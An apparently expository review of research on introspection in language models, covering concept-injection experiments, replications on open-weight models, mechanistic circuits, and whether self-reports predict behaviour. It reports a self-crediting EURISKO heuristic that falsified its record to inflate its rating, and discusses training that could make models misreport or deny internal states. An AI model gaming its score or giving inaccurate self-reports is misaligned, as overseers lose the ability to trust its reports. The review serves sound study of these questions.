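1. Everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its activations, but nobody calls that introspection.
2. Introspection in the strong sense therefore requires a representation about another internal state, and not just an effect of that state.
3. A simple trigger can produce accurate reports without any such representation. For example, a mechanism could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large.
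4. Accurate reports are therefore not enough. Researchers also need cases in which a trigger and a real monitor would produce different reports, and eventually evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

Singh and colleagues compare the requirement to reflection in programming languages such as 3-Lisp, where a program can both use its own state and read a description of it.

Under these conditions, self-simulation counts as privileged access but not as second-order computation. If a model works out that it would write "Fuji" and then takes the second letter, it is reasoning about a word rather than its own state. Concept injection, which adds a pattern directly to the activations, also meets the access condition by design but does not establish how the model produces its report.

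The same gap remains in what Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices for imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, using randomly chosen weights for features of each option. The models never saw the weights and could not have guessed them from common sense. They reported how much each feature mattered in a separate conversation, so they can't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices. Their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that actually governed those choices. But the models may have learned a fact about their preferences in training and later retrieved it, rather than observing a decision as they made it.

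Philosophers disagree about the second step of the argument. Some say that a person asked whether they believe it will rain answers by thinking about the weather, without inspecting a belief. Others say that people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people. Singh and colleagues acknowledge these views and criticize only the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect their own activations.

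The fourth step is hard to carry out because Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for second-order computation. They suggest looking for a representation that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses to hedge or change course, and that researchers can separate from the cue that triggers it. The definition in *Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, likewise requires that a model be able to use its representation of its own state. Kumaran and colleagues found that an internal confidence signal controls abstention, which is evidence of use. But a simple trigger could also make a model abstain, so the finding doesn't settle whether the computation is second-order.

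### When a self-report predicts behaviour

A model's statement about itself can be useful even if the model has no representation of its own state. For many purposes, a user only needs to know whether the statement predicts what the model will do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether a model gives in to social pressure (sycophancy), a test of honesty about confidence, and a word-association test of implicit bias.

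Before each task, the models filled in one of two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the broad Big Five personality traits, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious." The other asked about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. The researchers varied the temperature, the random seed and the instructions to produce about 54 observations for each model and task, then measured whether a model's answers correlated with its behaviour.

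When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias. The personality questions predicted almost nothing on those tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. The researchers then repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

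| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The collapse for sycophancy happened because the models' behaviour changed between the two settings. Their self-reports stayed fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.59. With the questionnaire in view, the models tended to act in line with it, so the questionnaire was partly producing the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Testing a model this way would therefore reveal little about how sycophantic it would be when deployed without the questionnaire.

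When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models a character to play generally made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the link for any of the other nine. A chatbot given a cautious personality may therefore reliably describe itself as cautious without acting any more cautiously.

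On the implicit bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to be unbiased produced more stereotyped associations. Taking these reports literally would mislead an observer, but one who knew about the pattern could correct for it by treating a stronger stated intention as a sign of more stereotyped associations.

These correlations measure whether reports and behaviour vary together, not whether a model describes its usual behaviour correctly. A model that always said it resisted social pressure, and always did, would describe itself accurately but show no correlation, because neither its reports nor its behaviour would vary.

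### Introspective reports and useful reports

Kocielnik and colleagues did not include an outside observer, so their experiment can't show whether the models had privileged access to their own tendencies. The reports on honesty would be useful with or without such access. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the model had an advantage over the observer in predicting the second letter of its answer, but that prediction had no practical use. Predicting whether Llama would give in to "Are you sure?" could help a user, but GPT-4o did this slightly better than Llama itself.

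A self-report can be useful even if an outsider can match it. GPT-4o needed thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour to predict it, and most users have no such record. For them, asking the model may be the easiest way to get the information, provided somebody has checked such reports against behaviour in separate conversations. Privileged access matters more when no outsider has the necessary evidence, for example when a model is new or when an internal state leaves no sign in the model's output.

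If a model judges itself from the same surface cues an observer would use, the observer's agreement gives little reassurance, because both can make the same mistake. The students who had read about the messy crib agreed closely with those who had only imagined reading about it, and both groups were wrong.

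## Changing internal states to test reports

Researchers can test a model's reports about its current internal state by changing that state while keeping the text the same. An observer who has only the conversation so far cannot detect this, so if the model's report changes, the cause must be inside the model.

### Concept injection

Lindsey's version of the test, concept injection, works like this for the concept of bread:

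1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply.
2. Do the same with many other words, average the results, and subtract the average from the activations for bread. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers that should represent bread and little else.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher will inject a "thought" in half of the trials. Ask whether the model detects one and what it is about.
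4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the bread vector to its activations at the same layer.
5. Run the same conversation without adding anything, and compare the answers.

Injection changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is the vector and α is the injection strength. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the word "bread" gave (2, 5, 1) while the average word gave (2, 1, 1). Then v would be the difference, (0, 4, 0), and a strength of 2 would add 8 to the middle number. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

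Lindsey tried this with 50 words on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Another model judged the answers, counting an answer as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the most favourable strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

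Most injections failed. The model usually missed weak ones, and very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or write nonsense. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied having any injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm, so its report was wrong even though the injection had clearly influenced its words.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

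| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report matches the state | The model names the injected concept |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report | The model claims a detection after an injection but not without one |
| Internality | The state's influence does not pass through the model's own output | The claim comes before the concept appears in the answer |
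| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before reporting it | Indirect evidence only |

The last criterion excludes cases in which the state directly produces the words of the report. If a researcher injects "love" and asks what the model is thinking about, the model may answer "love" only because the injection made that word likely, without registering anything about itself. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Injecting "love" does not directly produce the answer "yes", so the model presumably needs an extra step to give that answer. Lindsey acknowledges that this does not directly demonstrate such a step. Singh and colleagues set a similar standard by requiring second-order computation.

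Even a successful answer contains claims that the test can't check. Opus 4.1 described one injected pattern as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. The experiment supports the model's detection of the pattern and its name for the concept, but the rest of the description may be confabulation.

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injections to the model. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply. In its next reply, the model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the word's vector into the activations from before the word, the model said it had intended the word. This report was false, since Lindsey had inserted the word, but it was grounded because it depended on the earlier activations. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different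 mechanisms.

### Whether an injection just makes the model say yes

An injection might disturb a model enough that it answers "yes" to any question it would normally answer with "no". Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions of this kind and found that injections did not increase its "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed a detection only because doing so let it talk about bread. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that allowed the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

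Other researchers found more bias in open-weight models. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that injections could shift Llama 3.1 8B's answers towards "yes", which makes a yes-or-no test misleading. *Introspection or entropy*, a forum post that repeats the experiment on open models, accepts that Lindsey's results are evidence of accuracy and grounding, but argues that they don't establish internality or metacognitive representation.

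Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the most thorough checks in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Like Lindsey, they found little bias on ordinary factual questions. They then asked absurd questions using the wording of the injection prompt, telling Qwen that Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind in half of the trials. Without an injection, Qwen always answered no. With a strong injection at one of the more sensitive layers, it answered yes in 16% of its coherent answers. At the same setting, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands.

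For the real question, the rate at comparable settings was between 30% and 60%, so bias explains part of the effect but apparently not all of it. At many other layers, bias might explain the whole effect, because Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

At some layers, Qwen's detection rate was higher when it was asked about itself than when it was asked about another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but they later withdrew that interpretation. The question about another model had used a longer prompt, and when they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate dropped too. Some of the gap remained when they used a shorter question about another model, but the results depended so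 much on wording that they no longer put much weight on that gap.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald also measured how often models detected an injection separately from how often they named the injected concept, while Lindsey's score combines the two. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither named the right concept in more than 14% of cases at any layer. These percentages cover only coherent answers. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%.

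The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

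Three further experiments suggest that the correct guesses came from something other than recognition:

- The researchers made the concept word appear in the model's own earlier reply, where the model could read it. This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and caused no false alarms in trials without an injection.
- They stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the middle and later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
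- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at an early layer and 43 for a later one.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. The continuing injection then sometimes pushes the right word into the answer. In a statement such as "I detect an injected thought about apples", the claim to have detected a thought would be grounded, but the topic would be confabulated. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own judgements.

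Their conclusion applies to two open-weight models, and Claude may work differently, but Lindsey's own results give it some support. When Lindsey injected random vectors, which correspond to no particular concept, Opus 4.1 claimed to detect something in 9 of 100 trials. It then named things like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. Random vectors also had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect.

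A broader objection is that the models may be detecting any anomaly, including one in the text. Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulated input. One of Lindsey's experiments suggests otherwise. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked for either the sentence or the word the model was thinking about. All the Claude models did substantially better than chance at distinguishing the two. But the prompt told the model which one to report, while Singh and colleagues tested the harder task of identifying where an anomaly came from.

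### How an altered state becomes a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B. They found patterns in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". When an injection disturbs the activations, patterns in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers, suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

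This explains how a model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. The gates receive signals of an anomaly from many sources and can respond without information about which concept caused it.

The group also tested whether some concept vectors happen to contain a push towards "yes". They split each vector into two parts, one along the direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones, and the remainder. Both parts affected detection, so a single direction could not explain everything. When they replaced the first part of a detected concept with that of an undetected one, detection fell from 66% to 39%. Replacing the remainder instead lowered it to 44%. They also injected the difference between two detected concepts, and then the same vector reversed. In 23% of pairs, both versions triggered a detection, whereas a simple push towards "yes" would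 have become a push towards "no" when reversed.

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish every training stage, useful detection first appeared when training used pairs of better and worse answers. Any single subject area of this training data was enough to produce the ability, and none was necessary. The ability therefore looks like a by-product of the training method, since the data did not teach it directly.

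In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the yes-or-no question. They gave a model ten labelled words and injected a concept into the activations at one of them, or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its answer, so the model had no earlier output of its own to read. The labels were digits, letters or number words, either in order or shuffled.

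| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection | Lowest "none" score for any set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models could locate injections. They were less reliable at not naming a position when there was no injection. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama named one in about 87% of those trials. The scores also come from favourable conditions, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

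The researchers then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens. Gate heads influence whether the model reports any position, and router heads, only one or two in each model, influence which position it reports. In one test, the researchers gave the gate heads values from an injection at one position and the router heads values from an injection at another. The model usually reported the router heads' position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried a position.

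Zou and colleagues reject the idea that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They think detecting a change inside oneself is introspective if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, and that the separation between gates and routers suggests the report is more than a direct translation of the injected pattern. Singh and colleagues could reply that simple triggers, one for each position, could produce the same reports. The two groups could agree on everything the circuit does and still disagree about whether to call it introspection.

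A gate that works for strong artificial injections may not respond to the states people usually ask about, such as doubt or a hidden motive. None of these experiments tested whether it does, which is the more pressing question for anyone who has to rely on the report.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked less of the models and still got a negative result. While eight open-weight models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, Ferrara either altered part of their computation or only pretended to, and asked them whether anything had changed. In the main set of 11,216 paired trials, the models' answers distinguished real changes from pretended ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

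One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every scorable trial, so its answers carried no information about the change. But its confidence in that answer tended to be lower when there had been a real change, with an AUROC of 0.647, so a researcher could learn a little by comparing its confidence across many trials.

Ferrara also checked that the activations contained information about the alterations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read activations, distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. Ferrara then trained a model to report such changes. This model classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones correctly, although its training had not included those alterations. So the information was present and a model could learn to report it, but the ordinary models had no working way to turn it into a report.

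Zou and colleagues' models were similar in size to Ferrara's, and they succeeded in reporting changes. The two findings are compatible, because Zou and colleagues selected conditions under which reporting worked well and gave the model ten places to choose from. Together, the findings suggest that small models can report some internal changes under favourable conditions, but shouldn't be expected to report an arbitrary one. Ferrara's result may not hold for larger models, because those tested had at most 15 billion parameters. Ferrara also planned to compare each change with a random one that did equal damage to the model's output, but matched the damage properly in only one model.

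*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well OLMo 3 32B could report changes to its internal states over the course of training. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences, altered its internal representation of one, and asked which one they had altered. Early in training, a linear probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training on text, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%, so the model had learned to use information that was available almost from the start.

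Even in a network with random parameters and no training, the probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues infer that an injection leaves an obvious trace of its location, so a model can report that location without any wider ability to inspect its computation. Naming the altered sentence may be closer to detecting an anomaly than to understanding the content.

The 89.6% also depended on the layer, and fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the injection at layer 6 instead of the first layer. Half of their injections were random vectors, so the model must have located at least 79% of those to average 89.6%. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the models located random vectors less often than chance. A result about what kind of change a model can report may therefore hold only for a particular layer and strength.

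OLMo could locate injections before any post-training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that reliable detection required it. The results probably differ because the questions were different. Rubin and colleagues told the model that at least one sentence might be altered and made it choose among nine, so it never had to decide whether there was enough evidence to report anything. Post-training may matter mainly for that decision.

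### When the question changes the state

Researchers and developers also ask models to rate their own states numerically, for example in model welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state, they built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it acted in opposite ways, such as happy and sad. To check the probes, they pushed the activations in the happy direction, and a separate model usually judged the resulting responses to be happier.

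Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, the researchers read the probes, asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, and removed the question so that it wouldn't affect later turns. Over the conversations, the average ratings for all four states went up, but the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus went down.

The ratings were more closely related to the activations after the question than to those before it. Where there was a clear positive link, the probe score before the question accounted for 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the score after it accounted for 13.6%. The question itself typically moved the state by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far, so the emotional topic was not responsible for the shift.

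Smith's 3-Lisp avoided this kind of disturbance by examining a program with code that ran at a separate level. In a language model, the question enters the same context and activations as everything else. Researchers can avoid the disturbance by reading the activations before they ask, as Martorell and Bianchi did, but then they no longer rely on the model's report.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the test for grounding. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along the direction for a state, the rating of that state moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. By that standard, most of the ratings were grounded. But the rating followed its own probe more closely than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratings of happiness followed the probe for interest far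 more closely than the probe for happiness. Such a rating depends on the model's internal state but doesn't measure happiness. To rule this out, researchers have to change other states too and check that the report stays the same.

### Shiller's replication and what defenders can reply

In December 2026, a year after Lindsey's experiments first appeared, Shiller (2026) published *LLM Introspection* with Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration. The paper reviews the results and repeats the existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also tests how far explanations that don't involve introspection can account for the results, and examines how a model's tendency to deny having mental states affects its answers.

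Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The results don't disprove introspection in language models, because the models most plausibly capable of it are closed and only their developers can alter the activations, which the decisive tests require. But Shiller argues that since similar behaviour in open models has other explanations, researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different.

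The conclusion depends partly on what one expected beforehand. Shiller assumes that nobody should presume current training is likely to produce introspection. That seems reasonable, because ordinary training text contains no examples of injected vectors. Someone who expected introspection to emerge from general ability could read the same mixed results as early signs of it. Lindsey's data give that view limited support. The two most capable Claude models did best, but performance among the others did not closely follow capability.

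Defenders can reasonably argue that the effect is more than a bias towards "yes". Macar and colleagues found a mechanism that a single push towards "yes" can't explain, and Zou and colleagues' models named positions, which such a push wouldn't help them do. Neither finding shows that models can read their own states in general, but each makes it harder to dismiss the detection of injections as an accident of wording.

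Failures to report are also limited evidence that a model can't detect changes to its internal states. Post-training teaches many models to deny having such states, and Macar and colleagues found that such habits can hide an ability. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate at which it also identified the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose much less, from zero to 7.3%. Ferrara's negative result might partly reflect a similar reluctance, although reluctance alone wouldn't explain why most models' answers didn't track the changes even slightly.

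The weakest reply is that Claude may be different. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another forum post, found no case that met Lindsey's strict standard. When the injections were strong enough for Llama to name the concept reliably, its text became nonsensical. Lederman and Mahowald got some correct names in coherent answers from the same model, using many more concepts and a looser standard. The post suggests that Anthropic's post-training may explain the difference. That may be right, but only Anthropic can test it on Claude, and Lindsey's experiments covered only models older than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

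The older programs didn't need such tests because their designers had guaranteed the link between state and report, as Soar's designers did for its record of an impasse. An injection experiment supports a conclusion about only one model, one kind of state and one way of asking. If a developer retrains the model or a user rewords the question, researchers have to show the link again.

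## How training and reward shape self-reports

Retraining can change what a system reports without changing the state the report describes. Most of the older programs avoided this problem because nothing in them depended on whether anyone liked their reports. MYCIN, for example, displayed the same rule whether or not the doctor found it convincing. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, was an exception because it rated its own rules using a record of which rules had led to which discoveries, and one of the rules falsified that record.

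### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

Lenat (1983) describes EURISKO, a program that searched for new ideas in areas such as mathematics, chip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it". EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so heuristics could create, alter and delete one another.

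Each concept in EURISKO had a rating called Worth, from 0 to 1000. In the war game, the energy gun's rating fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried it kept losing to heavily armoured ones. Heuristics had ratings too, and EURISKO selected the higher-rated ones when other considerations were equal.

To rate a heuristic fairly, a program needs a record of what the heuristic has produced. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer With a Mind of Its Own*, every concept at first listed Lenat as its creator, but as the program went on playing, more and more of them listed a heuristic. Lenat's (1981) log of one run shows how the program used such records. Each task it proposes lists the heuristics that deserve credit for it. After a task has produced new concepts, one rule looks up the heuristics credited with them and picks out any whose earlier products have all gone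 unused. It then deletes those with very low ratings.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. H59 turned out to be adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture had a high rating. Lenat doesn't give the formula that turned discoveries into Worth, but H59's rise implies that every heuristic on the list gained Worth. A heuristic that had discovered nothing could therefore get credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

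EURISKO generated new rules and rated them by their records, so a rule that falsified its own record, as H59 did, could rise to the top without having any motive.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He solved this by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. This partly abandoned the original design, which deliberately did not distinguish between ordinary rules and rules about rules.

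Protected code can stop a rule from tampering with its score, but it doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. Lenat also reviewed the war game results after about every 12 hours of running time, deleting heuristics that seemed invalid and "rewarding those he understood and liked". This presumably could have favored a clear heuristic over an obscure one that worked better.

A language model normally can't edit the score it receives in post-training, but the people or programs that score its answers usually can't see its internal states. Suppose a model is in some unusual state half the time, and the graders mark any claim to be in that state as a mistake. A model that always denied being in the state would get full marks, while one that always reported correctly would get half. Training would then favour the denial, and the model's reports would become less accurate as its score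 improved.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied a model whose answers left out information that its middle layers contained. They injected concepts such as love, bread and death into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a short, prewritten exchange. They stopped the injection before asking whether the model had detected anything, so it could only use traces left in the stored activations. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" instead of collecting written answers.

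With a plain description of the experiment, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone reading the model's answers would have concluded that it had not detected the injection.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities as if the network ended there. After an injection, a signal for "yes" appeared at about layer 48 of 64. The probability of "yes" approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Because the lens shows only what the network would produce if it stopped early, this fall does not mean the model decided on "yes" and then changed its mind. Information about the injection was present in the earlier layers, and the final layers weakened its effect on the answer.

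Adding a document to the prompt raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%. The document explained how a transformer can use its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper on introspection. The false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%. If the document had simply encouraged the model to claim introspection, false alarms should have risen much more.

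Bias may still explain part of the result. Injections barely affected answers to factual questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen. But they moved answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. An injection may therefore make the model more likely to change its answer when it is unsure.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. They measured in bits how much its choices revealed about the true concept, with 3.17 bits meaning perfect identification. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. A poetic prompt about concepts "echoing", combined with a text on the history of introspection in human psychology, produced the highest figure, 1.66 bits. Even then, the model never identified cats or bread.

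The wording of the question mattered at least as much as the information in the document. The researchers scored detection by averaging the model's accuracy with and without injections, so that guessing would score 50%. The model scored 50.1% with the plain prompt and about 70% with the document. The best score, 84%, came from asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", after a passage of meaningless filler text. That question is easier to answer without self-monitoring, because injecting a concept might directly make it seem salient. The model also did about as well when the prompt wrongly claimed that the researchers had retrained its parameters, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done.

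Accurate information about introspection doesn't always help either. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons why the signal fades. Post-training may penalise claims to unusual abilities, ordinary text may make such claims unlikely, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. They didn't test these explanations. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected far more injections after they removed its tendency to refuse requests, which supports the first explanation, but in a different model.

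It is also unclear what the fading signal represents. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in two larger models. They argue that reading a concept from the middle layers shows only that the injection still has an effect, not that the model has recognised it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their results are good evidence that a model can contain usable information despite its denial, but weaker evidence that it would otherwise have given an introspective report.

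### Accurate reports that nobody trained

Training can also improve self-reports without rewarding them. In Plunkett and colleagues' 2025 experiment, GPT-4o could partly report preferences it had learned only by making choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models to see what changed inside them.

Each model learned to choose for 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, might be choosing between two washing machines. Each machine has five features, scaled from 0 to 1, and Samsa has a random weight for each feature. Suppose his weights are −2 for noise and −1 for price, and the machines are equal on the other features. A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores −1.3. A loud, cheap one with noise 0.8 and price 0.1 scores −1.7, so he buys the quiet one. The model is given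 the two descriptions and the right choice, but never the weights.

The researchers then estimated which weights best explained the model's own choices and, in a new conversation, asked the model to state the weights. They measured the accuracy of its reports by the correlation between the two sets of weights.

All the Qwen3 models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. In a longer study of the 32-billion model, accurate reports appeared well after accurate choices.

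| Stage of training | Choices matched the intended preferences | Reports matched the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model would have performed competently on a behavioural test, but its description of its own preferences would have been nearly useless.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another. In the later version of the model, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than before. They hypothesize that the model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that a preference must be available early enough for this machinery to use it. This fits the structure of a transformer, in which a layer can't use a pattern that forms in a later layer.

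The researchers tested the idea on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which had failed to report its preferences after ordinary training. When they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still learned to choose well and its reports became much more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of two training stages, because they controlled where the model could store the preferences.

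They also looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require reading the report. They trained 32 pairs of small additions to the model, each pair covering one new character. In each pair, one addition was built on the version of the model that reported accurately and the other on the version that didn't. For each addition, they estimated how much every component contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

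This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same information as the choices, as grounding requires. But all 32 accurate reporters shared one underlying version of the model and all 32 inaccurate ones shared another, so other differences between those versions could partly explain the difference in similarity. Like Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, the test concerns lasting preferences, not decisions in progress.

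### Training on the reports themselves

A more direct approach is to train a model on correct reports about its states. But the model may learn which answer people expect in each situation without learning to use the state. If the training examples pair difficult questions with "I'm not sure", the model can learn to say this whenever a question looks difficult. Its reports will then be accurate on similar questions even though they are not based on its state.

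Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, tries to avoid this by choosing states with a definite, checkable value. Proprioception is people's sense of where their arms and legs are, even with their eyes closed. Geiping's main example uses models in which some layers each contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. A question might be which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat", which has 256 possible answers in one model. Other questions are which next word the model ranked third most likely, or what probability it gave to the word that actually followed.

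These questions are easy to check with access to the activations, but hard to answer from the text alone. Geiping sets three conditions for a genuine report of this kind:

- The state exists independently of the report, so an observer with full access to the model can check it and reporting doesn't change it.
- Text produced by the model doesn't directly reveal the state.
- When the state changes naturally, the report changes too, even if the text stays the same.

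The training answers also have to describe the model as it is now. Suppose a researcher records that the router sends "cat" to expert 40, but training then changes the parameters so that the router sends "cat" to expert 112. A model that reads its router correctly will now answer 112 and be marked wrong. It can give the expected answer only by learning to associate the text "cat" with 40. Outdated labels therefore train the model to answer from the text instead of reading its router, and Geiping recommends taking each label from the current version of the model.

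Current labels don't entirely remove the problem, because if the router nearly always sends "cat" to the same expert, the model can memorise that pairing. This is why the third condition is the most important. Geiping reports that open-weight models learned to answer several kinds of question about their internal states without losing general ability.

Most earlier training methods lacked at least one of the properties Geiping wanted. Some taught models to predict their own behaviour, which an outsider can also observe. Others taught them to detect injections, which change a model's current activations but never occur in ordinary use.

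In 2023, Perez and Long proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the models would then answer uncheckable questions more honestly. In Geiping's terms, the training would cover proprioception and the hoped-for benefit would be introspection. A model's success at naming experts doesn't show that it can report accurately on the states people care about most. It might learn to report its router's choices and still answer questions about its motives in whatever way post-training had made likely.

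Several tests can help to separate access to a state from knowledge of the expected answer.

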